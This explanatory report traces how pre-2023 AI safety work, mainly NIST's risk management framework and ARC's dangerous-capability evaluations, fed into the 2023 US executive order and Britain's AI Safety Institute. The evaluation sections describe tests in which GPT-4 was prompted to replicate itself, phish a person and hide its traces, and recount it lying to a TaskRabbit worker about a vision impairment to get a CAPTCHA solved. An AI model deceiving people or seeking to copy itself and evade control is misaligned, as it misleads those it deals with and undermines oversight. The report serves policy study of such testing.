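# How AI safety groundwork laid before 2023 was used after ChatGPT

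## What existed before ChatGPT, and how to tell whether it was used

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a computer program that learns from vast amounts of text to read, write and hold a conversation. OpenAI had worked on such models for years, but the public had barely heard of them. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com editors, 2025) credits the chatbot with record growth for a technology product. Within about a year, the United States had issued an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted a summit of governments on AI's dangers, and the European Union had agreed on a law covering models like the one behind ChatGPT.

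A small group of researchers, non-profits and funders, known as the AI safety field, had worried for years that people might use advanced AI to make weapons or attack computer networks, or that the systems themselves might slip out of human control. Some had designed tests, collected data and trained people for a time when governments would care. Much of what governments adopted in 2023 resembles that work, or the work of standards bodies and legislators who never thought of themselves as part of the field. But resemblance is weak evidence of influence. This section starts with what was available to use.

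### The field in November 2022

*Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the most extreme risks, about two thirds of them in technical research. 80,000 Hours raised the estimate to 400 that December, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Estimates for policy work alone ranged from about 55 people to about 150, partly because counters disagreed over how many staff of general technology-policy institutes to include.

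AI safety also had little money. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, around $50 million went towards reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while billions went towards making AI more capable. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, had just disappeared. It gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August 2022, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, nineteen days before ChatGPT came out.

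Most of the field did technical research on how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and how to detect when they do not. The researchers worked in teams at OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's London-based laboratory) and Anthropic (a company founded by former OpenAI staff), in university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and at non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Most of these organisations were young, and at least nine of the technical organisations active in late 2022 had started work in 2021 or 2022.

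Policy work, which people in the field call governance, deals with the norms, laws and institutions that shape how AI affects society, in companies as well as governments. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an essay from the weeks between the 2020 US election and Joe Biden's inauguration, defines it in roughly this way. The work was done mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University in Washington, and a handful of smaller groups.

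Government officials can write a reporting duty into a rule or hire someone to test a model, but they have little use for a theorem about idealised machines. Policy research was closer to something governments could use, but even its main funder, Open Philanthropy, hesitated over what to ask for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk of catastrophe, or it might raise the risk by favouring countries with weaker safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this problem "sign uncertainty" and illustrated it with numbers. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit is worth 40 units on average. If the 60% splits into a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units.

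The foundation paid for some advocacy, as well as research, scholarships and advice to officials, but it admitted that it had no concrete list of policy goals worth pursuing. The field was therefore more likely to have knowledgeable people than finished bills in November 2022.

Open Philanthropy also made grants well outside the AI safety field. By 2020 it had funded the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Wilson Center, which all employed analysts of defence and foreign policy. It was willing to fund work on immediate problems by people who had no interest in its long-term concerns, if the work seemed likely to help. Others produced useful material with little or no help from the field. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, was drafting a guide to managing AI risks because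 Congress had told it to. European legislators had been arguing over an AI law since 2021. Economists had studied automation and the cost of computing for their own reasons.

### The events of 2022 to 2025

The surge in public and government attention runs from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2024. These are its main dates, with one from its aftermath:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
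- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- **22 March 2023:** In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures to date, the signatories ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which leading scientists and company heads sign.
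- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **8 December 2023:** EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act.
- **21–22 May 2024:** South Korea and Britain hold a second summit, in Seoul.
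- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office.

The deal on the European law came less than nine months after the pause letter. That is very little time to invent a regulatory idea, debate it with specialists and persuade a legislature, so existing work might have mattered.

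### Kingdon's policy window

Political scientists call a period like this a policy window. The term comes from John Kingdon, who studied US federal policymaking on health and transport and set out his account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as an often brief chance to join three "streams" of activity that otherwise run separately. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, people inside and outside government develop ideas and solutions, whether or not anyone in power is interested. The political stream includes everything that makes a politician willing to act, such as a change of government, the public mood, and pressure from parties and interest groups.

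Kingdon thought that attention moves too fast for officials to follow the textbook order of noticing a problem, studying the options and choosing the best one. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, explain that attention lurches from issue to issue, while a workable solution takes time. One person proposes it, others reconsider and modify it, and specialists gradually get used to it, a process Kingdon called softening. A proposal begun only when the problem reaches the front pages will probably arrive late. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that people may need to produce solutions before a problem gets attention, and add that most windows for major change close unused.

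Kingdon calls the people who join the streams policy entrepreneurs. They "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", he writes in a passage quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*. He did not think they were very powerful. Cairney and Jones recall that he compared them to surfers, who can ride a big wave but cannot make one. On this account, the AI safety field could have mattered in 2023 without causing the surge, which a commercial product set off. To matter, it needed a solution ready and someone close enough to government to offer it.

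The theory is easy to apply, and so easy to misapply, because almost any new law can look in hindsight like a meeting of three streams. DeLeo and colleagues collected 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite this literature and found that only 334, about a tenth, set out to apply the theory, according to their abstracts. Cairney and Jones examined 41 applications, most of them from a specialist's own list of good examples, and judged that few engaged seriously with other theories of policymaking.

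Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, offer a rival account to Kingdon's. They hold that some large policy changes follow a sudden rush of attention, without the long period of softening. Cairney and Jones summarise them as saying that this happens where decisions fall to bodies with little commitment to existing policy. AI in late 2022 came close to fitting that description, since hardly any government had rules for general-purpose models. If Baumgartner and Jones have the better explanation, governments might have acted in 2023 even without prepared ideas, and a match between an old proposal and a new rule is weaker evidence that the proposal was used than Kingdon's readers tend to assume.

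People in AI policy adopted his vocabulary anyway. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) wrote that organisations concerned with the most capable models saw a window opening after ChatGPT and worked hard to use it, but he thought by December 2024 that it had been too small for their ambitions. He counted the new government testing institutes as the main success. He doubted that the push had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely, partly because medium-sized accidents would have raised awareness in time without it. He gives reasons for this counterfactual claim but no test of it. Six months later, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used the phrase in official advice, warning that *policy windows do not remain open indefinitely*, a lesson it draws from the early governance of the internet.

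### Grades of uptake and three questions

Groundwork means the ideas, methods, data, organisations, networks and trained people that existed, or were well under way, before 30 November 2022. This definition includes a document published in January 2023 after a year and a half of drafting, but excludes a paper that someone began because of ChatGPT, however soon it came out.

Uptake is documented use of groundwork by a government or an AI company, and this report grades it at three levels. Work is *cited* if an official document or company policy names it. This is the lowest grade because a drafter can add a footnote after the decision is made. Work is *built in* if it supplies part of a text or procedure, such as a number in a rule or a test that staff actually run. This middle grade is close to what Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts as successful adoption,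 where officials select one idea among competitors and make it formal public policy, but it also covers companies' internal procedures. Work is *still in force*, the highest grade, if the text or procedure has effect in late 2026. A rule that a later president revokes stays at the middle grade.

The scale records only use and durability, so a poor idea can score as high as a good one. It also excludes the field's references to its own work. For example, the Future of Life Institute letter cited the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of the institute's own 2017 conference. The new campaign did use an older text, but that use earns no grade because an open letter is neither a government document nor a company policy.

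Three questions apply to every case. Was the work under way before 30 November 2022? Is there a documented path from it to the decision, such as a footnote, a named drafter or a recorded meeting? Would the result have been different without it? The answer to the first can usually be found from dates, and the answer to the second from archives. Evidence on the third is always indirect, because it is about what would have happened otherwise.

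The answers can differ, as they do in an older case that Open Philanthropy cites as an inspiration for its own grants. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter, later US defence secretary, and his colleagues wrote a report on controlling the arsenal. Shortly before publication they presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting arranged by Carnegie's president. Later that year the senators introduced the law behind the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which by 2013 had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

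Carter's report was ready when the senators needed it, but according to Open Philanthropy, the foundations funded the work once they saw the Soviet Union begin to fracture. That makes the report a fast response to a crisis. The equivalent after ChatGPT would be a study begun in early 2023, which would be too late to count as groundwork.

The documented path, by contrast, is about as good as such evidence gets. The meeting and its participants are known. Nunn said in 1995 that the report had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar then brought in other senators and built a consensus within three to four weeks. Carter stayed after the briefing to draft the legislation with three of the senators' aides.

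Carter himself gave the reason for doubt about the third question. In a book with William Perry, he recalled that Nunn, Lugar and their staff turned out to be working on a similar scheme already. He had a strong motive to claim more for his report, which makes the admission more credible. There would probably have been some kind of bill without him. He may have changed its wording, its speed, or the number of senators behind it, and Nunn's recollection most supports the last of these.

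The third question therefore has two parts: whether there would have been a decision without the groundwork, and whether it would have had the same content. For 2023, the answer to the first part will often be yes, because ChatGPT alone gave governments a strong reason to act. Groundwork is more likely to have affected the content, and whether decision-makers had a rival draft available can be evidence of this.

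## The NIST risk management framework and the 2023 US executive order

The use of earlier safety work is easiest to trace in decisions for which officials already had a usable text, such as President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its guide to managing AI risks nine months earlier, and had drafted most of it before ChatGPT came out.

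### A timetable set before ChatGPT

NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops standards and methods of measurement but cannot punish companies that ignore them. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to write the risk management framework. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, the work took 18 months, and more than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government contributed.

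NIST developed the framework in public. It asked for information in 2021 and published a concept paper that December. In March 2022 it released a full draft, which gave January 2023 as the date for version 1.0 (NIST, 2022). A second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), followed on 18 August, with comments due by 29 September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NIST published version 1.0, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), as planned on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

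### The four functions

NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any kind or size that build, buy or use AI. The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its core is four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 72 numbered outcomes.

Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. Under Govern, the city makes a senior official responsible for the chatbot, checks which laws apply, adds it to a list of the AI systems in use, and plans how to retire it safely. Under Map, staff write down who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong. A tenant might lose a home because the chatbot gave the wrong deadline for an appeal. Staff estimate how likely and how serious each such outcome is, consult people outside the project, and make an initial decision on whether to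 go ahead.

Under Measure, the city tests the chatbot on questions like those residents ask, compares its error rates for different groups, and brings in assessors who did not build it. It also records the risks it cannot measure. Under Manage, the city decides whether the chatbot should go live and whether to reduce, avoid or accept each serious risk or transfer it to someone else. Somebody must be able to switch the chatbot off, and residents need a way to report errors and appeal.

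NIST lets organisations pick the outcomes that suit them, rather than treat the framework as a checklist, and work in any order once Govern is in place. It also leaves each organisation to set its own "risk tolerance", the level of risk it will accept, within whatever the law requires.

NIST is much firmer about AI systems that present unacceptable risks, advising that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. A version of this advice was in the August 2022 draft, before there was any public campaign to halt dangerous AI development and seven months before the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to pause, but few people noticed it.

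### What the Berkeley researchers proposed

Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted NIST to go further. The agency had signalled that it was open to covering catastrophic risks but wanted practical instructions rather than principles, and the researchers assumed that it might lack the resources to write them in any depth. They wrote some themselves in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), as "small, simple pieces" that NIST could copy into its own guidance.

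They required each piece they proposed to be easy to understand, to fit the risk procedures that businesses already used, and to stand alone, so that NIST could reject one without losing the rest. Each piece also had to be safe to leave in place for about ten years. Ideas that didn't meet these conditions went onto a list for later versions.

Four pieces passed:

- a procedure for finding unintended uses and misuses of a system, with advice on whom to invite (security staff for the misuses, sales staff for the unplanned benefits) and when to repeat it;
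- a way to include catastrophic risks to society in ordinary risk assessments;
- a set of questions about human rights;
- advice on reporting risk factors and incidents.

The second piece builds on NIST's existing scale for rating the impact of cybersecurity failures, whose top ratings covered "severe or catastrophic" effects. Barrett and his co-authors kept the scale and added factors that could push an AI system into that range. These included the same fault striking many essential services at once, a general-purpose model having many high-impact uses that its maker never planned, a system helping to improve AI itself, and a system pursuing a badly chosen goal. Kingdon's softening can also happen this way, when someone adds an unfamiliar worry to a table that officials have used for years.

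On 28 September 2022, a day before the deadline, the four researchers and Mark Nitzberg, executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, sent NIST detailed comments on the second draft. Their letter, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), was the group's fourth submission in about a year. The second draft, the letter and version 1.0 are all public, so anyone can compare them.

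| Second draft, August 2022 | Request, September 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations "will want to identify and track emergent risks" | Their efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks" | The requested words |
| "Adversarial use" of a model or its data | Add "(or abuse/misuse)" | "(or abuse or misuse)" added |
| "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The product to be deployed", so that testing comes first | "The AI system to be deployed" |
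| Map covers a system's intended uses | Make other beneficial uses a clearer part of it | "Potentially beneficial uses" listed |
| Measure and Manage cover "the most significant risks" | Cover all identified risks | Measure starts with the most significant; Manage covers high-priority risks only |
| Map does not clearly cover misuse when listing impacts | Add misuse cases there | Not added |
| Development should cease where catastrophic risks are present | Keep the passage | Kept, reworded |

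The first row is the best evidence that NIST used the letter, since two commenters are unlikely to suggest the same phrase. It falls short of proof, because the phrase about efforts that "will be enhanced" also appears in NIST's passage on fairness and may have been the agency's own. Hundreds of people commented on the drafts, and some of them may have asked for the same changes. Still, the letter is dated and addressed to a NIST official, Elham Tabassi, and several of the changes it requested appear in the next version. For the wording of a few sentences, the group's influence is about as well documented as it can be without a statement from NIST.

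The researchers' influence on the passage about ceasing development is only plausible. In the letter, they defend a sentence that NIST had already written. Their three earlier submissions may have helped persuade NIST to include it, but NIST had its own reasons to think about the subject. Barrett and his co-authors record that the concept paper of December 2021 already mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to keep ever more powerful systems aligned. NIST also loosened the sentence between the two versions. In the August version, work was to stop until people had "mitigated" the risks. In the January version, it was to stop until they had "managed" them, which in NIST's usage includes accepting a risk.

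Very little of the detailed guidance on catastrophic risk got into the framework. On the scale used here, a few phrases were built in, but the main proposals were not. In the February 2023 revision of their paper, Barrett and colleagues wrote that NIST had so far treated such risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed instructions. They had also made a smaller request, for a mention of the paper in the Playbook, the online collection of suggested actions that goes with the framework. They evidently expected to get it, because the revised paper opens with a note to readers coming from the framework's Map function.

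### Executive Order 14110

Nine months later, the White House responded to a year of alarm about AI with an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It opens with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure. The country should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy. The government should manage its own use of AI well and lead other countries. Safety comes first, but the order as a whole reflects the demands of many groups with no connection to the AI safety field. The order then defines its terms and gives instructions to federal agencies, many with deadlines set in days.

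The most important definition for the most advanced systems is "dual-use foundation model". It covers a model that learns from broad data, generally without people labelling the data first, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. These tasks include making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws to enable powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against these uses.

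The AI safety field had worried about that last danger for years, and it is striking to find it in a presidential order. But an executive order has no footnotes, and the text cannot show who proposed the phrase. (Reporters later traced part of the drafting to the RAND Corporation.)

The influence of NIST's framework on the order is easy to trace because the order refers to it by name. In section 4.1, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce a companion to the framework for generative AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content, and a companion to NIST's existing guide to secure software. NIST was also to start work on benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities and to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

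The red-teaming guidelines mattered because they were to set the standard for tests whose results the order required some companies to report to the government. The requirement applied to companies training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Until the guidelines existed, these companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

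Section 4.3 of the order could have made part of the voluntary framework binding on companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to work the framework into safety guidelines for this infrastructure. Once the guidelines were complete, officials had another 240 days to take steps towards making all or part of them compulsory.

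### What NIST delivered in 2024

NIST published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* on 26 July 2024, 270 days after the executive order. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests just over 200 actions, sorted under the framework's four functions. The first risk is easier access to information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a kind of catastrophe that version 1.0 had covered only in general terms. NIST released the secure-software companion on the same day, but the guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, by its new US AI Safety Institute, was still only a draft for comment.

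In 2022, Barrett and colleagues had proposed a separate profile for general-purpose AI, to be written after version 1.0 of the framework. Their proposal closely resembles the generative AI resource that the executive order called for, but NIST had its own plans for profiles, and version 1.0 named large language models as a possible subject. The White House was also responding to ChatGPT, so it would hardly have needed the Berkeley paper to think of generative AI.

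The timing gives the best clue to what would have happened without the framework. NIST spent 18 months on version 1.0 but had only nine for the companion, which could reuse the first document's vocabulary and structure and draw on many of its contributors. Without version 1.0, the White House would have had to wait longer, accept something less thorough or use another body's work. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already had a standard on AI risk management in draft in 2022, so the order would probably still have contained instructions on managing risk. NIST's groundwork made those instructions quicker to carry out and put them in American terms. Most of the credit for that goes to Congress and NIST, with a small share for the researchers at Berkeley.

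### After the revocation

When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, he ended its plan to make infrastructure guidelines compulsory. If officials had met every earlier deadline, the last would have fallen in late December 2024, about four weeks before the revocation.

The framework survived the revocation of the executive order because Congress had requested it in 2020, and a president could not revoke that request by signature. A president can still have the text edited, and *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Some of these subjects appear in version 1.0, which has a category under Govern on diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce and an outcome under Measure on the environmental impact of training models. The plan did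 not recommend removing the passage on ceasing development.

By early 2026 companies had put enough money into the framework to defend it. In February the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, which was preparing what they called "targeted modifications" to the framework. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they asked officials to keep its core structure and functions, and praised it for being voluntary and for providing a common language that works across jurisdictions. Business groups might have defended a stricter document much less warmly.

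In February 2026, a partnership led by the US Treasury, with executives from more than 100 financial institutions, announced a version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for the financial industry. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that this version keeps NIST's four functions and adds 230 controls, none of them mandatory. In December 2025, NIST issued a draft profile that combined the framework with its better-known Cybersecurity Framework, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains.

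In August 2026 NIST was revising the framework, according to its web page, but still offered version 1.0, published three and a half years earlier. This report therefore classes the framework as "still in force", but the executive order's use of it only as "built in".

NIST does not always draw on the framework, though. On 16 October 2026 it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take significant actions that nobody told them to take. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists the documents they are based on, all of which are about cybersecurity. One practice is still close to the framework's sentence about ceasing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), it calls for developers to assess the risks before a training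 run or test, and to start or resume only when their leadership is satisfied.

### Who borrows a voluntary framework

An obvious objection to counting any of this as success is that nobody is legally required to follow the framework. NIST partly concedes this in version 1.0, warning that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

Barrett and colleagues argued in 2022 that insurers and courts may come to expect reasonable use of NIST's guidance as a sign of due care, and that legislators sometimes turn voluntary standards into law. If courts did come to expect it, a developer sued over a harmful system would have to explain why it had skipped steps that its competitors took.

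The evidence is best for legislators. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) noted that they had used NIST's work before. New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, for example, drew on earlier NIST work. State legislators have since done the same with AI. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems, as signed, offered a legal defence to companies that followed NIST's framework and corrected their own violations, though legislators postponed the law before it took effect. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which NIST wrote under the since-revoked executive order, or with a comparable framework.

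There is much less evidence about courts and insurers. Barrett and his co-authors reasoned by analogy with cybersecurity, where NIST had said that companies could use its framework to demonstrate due care. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* similarly suggest that regulators and plaintiffs could treat the newer cybersecurity profile for AI as a benchmark. These are predictions, and law firms that sell compliance advice have an interest in making them.

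A legislature that rewards companies for following the framework can make them keep records, run tests and put someone in charge. But the framework does not set a limit on how much danger is acceptable, because NIST left that to each organisation. A developer with a high enough tolerance for risk could work through all four functions and never conclude that it had to stop.

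## Dangerous-capability tests and the government institutes that adopted them

A limit on how dangerous a model may be is of little use unless someone can measure the danger, and in 2022 very few people were trying to. One small team in Berkeley, California, was testing whether a language model could earn money and copy itself onto new computers. In September 2023, less than fourteen months after the team advertised for testers, the British government named the team as a partner in its testing programme.

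### The Alignment Research Center's project

The team belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano had founded in 2021. Beth Barnes ran ARC's evaluations project. On 19 July 2022 she advertised for three to ten contractors, at $50 an hour, to join the three or four people already on the project.

In *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*, Barnes (2022) compared the work to a text-based game. The model tried to make money and copy itself, and the contractors worked out what would happen after each move. They also looked for steps that any attempt to gain power would require and that current models could not manage. Then they tried to prove themselves wrong by looking for a way around the step or a prompt that would get the model through it.

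In *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, a hiring notice from before December 2022, the team already wanted measurements that AI companies could tie promises to. For example, a company might promise that once a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would train nothing larger until it had also met a standard for alignment, the degree to which a model does what its developers intend. Several companies later adopted roughly similar rules. The team knew it was coaxing models into bad behaviour, and wanted to see them "trying to take over the world while they still can't succeed".

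### How a test works

Testers first choose a capability that could cause severe harm. ARC Evals, as the team came to call itself, chose "autonomous replication". A model with this capability could keep itself running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Letting a model try all of this would be unsafe, so testers break it into tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server.

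A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers then give it tools. At ARC Evals, a program repeatedly prompted the model for its next action, carried the action out and sent back the result. The model could run code, control a browser and write out its reasoning. If an action might hurt someone, the researchers simulated the result. For example, when a model tried to email a target, they diverted the message to a colleague, who replied according to the experiment's instructions.

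The testers also help the model, because they want to know what a determined user could get it to do. They reword the instructions, add software, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. If they help too little, a dangerous model looks harmless. They can also inflate the score if they refine their help on the same questions they later use for the test. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which later adopted the method, keeps the two sets of questions separate, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

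Tests are easiest to score when success produces something testers can check. In a "capture the flag" challenge, testers hide a piece of text in a computer system, and the model passes if it breaks in and finds the text. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking guide, and a person or another model applies it.

Finally, testers compare the score with a threshold. Setting one is difficult because a score on separate tasks does not directly show how dangerous a model is. Suppose replication takes ten steps, and a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. With one try at each step, it completes the sequence 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If it can retry each failed step once, its chance at each step rises to 99%, and it completes the sequence 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. The same model produces both results, so a threshold has to specify the test conditions.

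### What ARC found in GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists their fields, including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and education. The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. Another tester connected it to chemistry databases, a synthesis planner and a tool for checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds for sale. OpenAI warned that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

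OpenAI admitted that its choice of testers probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. One of these was power-seeking, and OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 to test for it. ARC's tasks included:

- carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person;
- installing a freely available language model on another server;
- planning sensibly and spotting its own weak points;
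- hiding its traces on the server it was using;
- hiring people through services such as TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

The test's best-known episode came in the last task, when the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

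The exchange showed that GPT-4 could lie usefully in a situation researchers had set up, but ARC found overall that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

ARC reached that finding without being able to fine-tune the model and without access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. In the report it published with the launch, OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need both before anyone could judge the released model reliably. The first outside test of this kind therefore gave the public information about a release but did not settle whether the released model was safe.

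ARC Evals published a fuller study later in 2023. According to its summary, *ARC Evals new report*, casual users without the ability to fine-tune were highly unlikely to get these versions of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude close to autonomous replication. But better prompts and software made a significant difference, and fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could too. The reassuring result applied to a particular kind of user and set of tools, and both could change without anyone training a new model.

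### From a practice to a policy proposal

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) set out how companies and governments could use dangerous-capability tests. It defined extreme risks as those on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It proposed separate tests for what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, since a model capable of causing harm may still refuse to.

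Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The others worked at the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Collective Intelligence Project, and the universities of Oxford, Cambridge, Toronto and Montreal, with one person holding posts at both Oxford and the Collective Intelligence Project. These affiliations gave the proposal weight with governments, because the three leading laboratories could hardly call their own employees' proposal unworkable. But 13 of the 21 authors worked for companies whose products would be tested.

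In their scheme, a developer tests its own models, gives outside researchers access, and submits to independent audits. It repeats the tests during training and before and after release, and a sufficiently worrying result delays or stops the work. Governments would track dangerous capabilities, pay for outside testing, require external audits of the most capable systems, and write the tests into the rules for releasing those systems.

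It is doubtful that the paper counts as groundwork laid before 2023. It thanks participants in two discussions held in February 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and cites the GPT-4 test as an example. But the practice it describes is older. ARC's project and OpenAI's recruitment of experts both date from the summer of 2022, and they gave the paper examples to cite when it called on governments to act.

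### The British taskforce becomes an institute

The British government first announced its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, Computer Weekly reported. Its stated purpose, according to a statement to Parliament, was to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. On 7 September, ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced systems.

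In a progress report that day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a model that writes software as well as a person could make cyberattacks worse, and that one that understands biology could make biological threats worse. It said a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". In a passage reproduced in *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, the Taskforce named ARC Evals among its first partners, mentioned that group's work on replication with OpenAI and Anthropic, and promised to cooperate closely with it before the Bletchley summit.

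That passage documents how ARC's project reached the government, though the government also drew on other organisations. By 30 October the taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had 11 partner organisations, whose fields Hogarth (2023) listed as biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour. Of the nine listed in techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, three came from the AI safety field: ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Others, such as the security firm Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, brought expertise from older professions.

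On 2 November, the second day of the summit, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The new body kept the research and testing, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The ministerial foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) gives the institute's mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

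Eleven countries and the leading AI companies agreed at Bletchley to collaborate on safety testing, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release.

### The US institute and the joint tests

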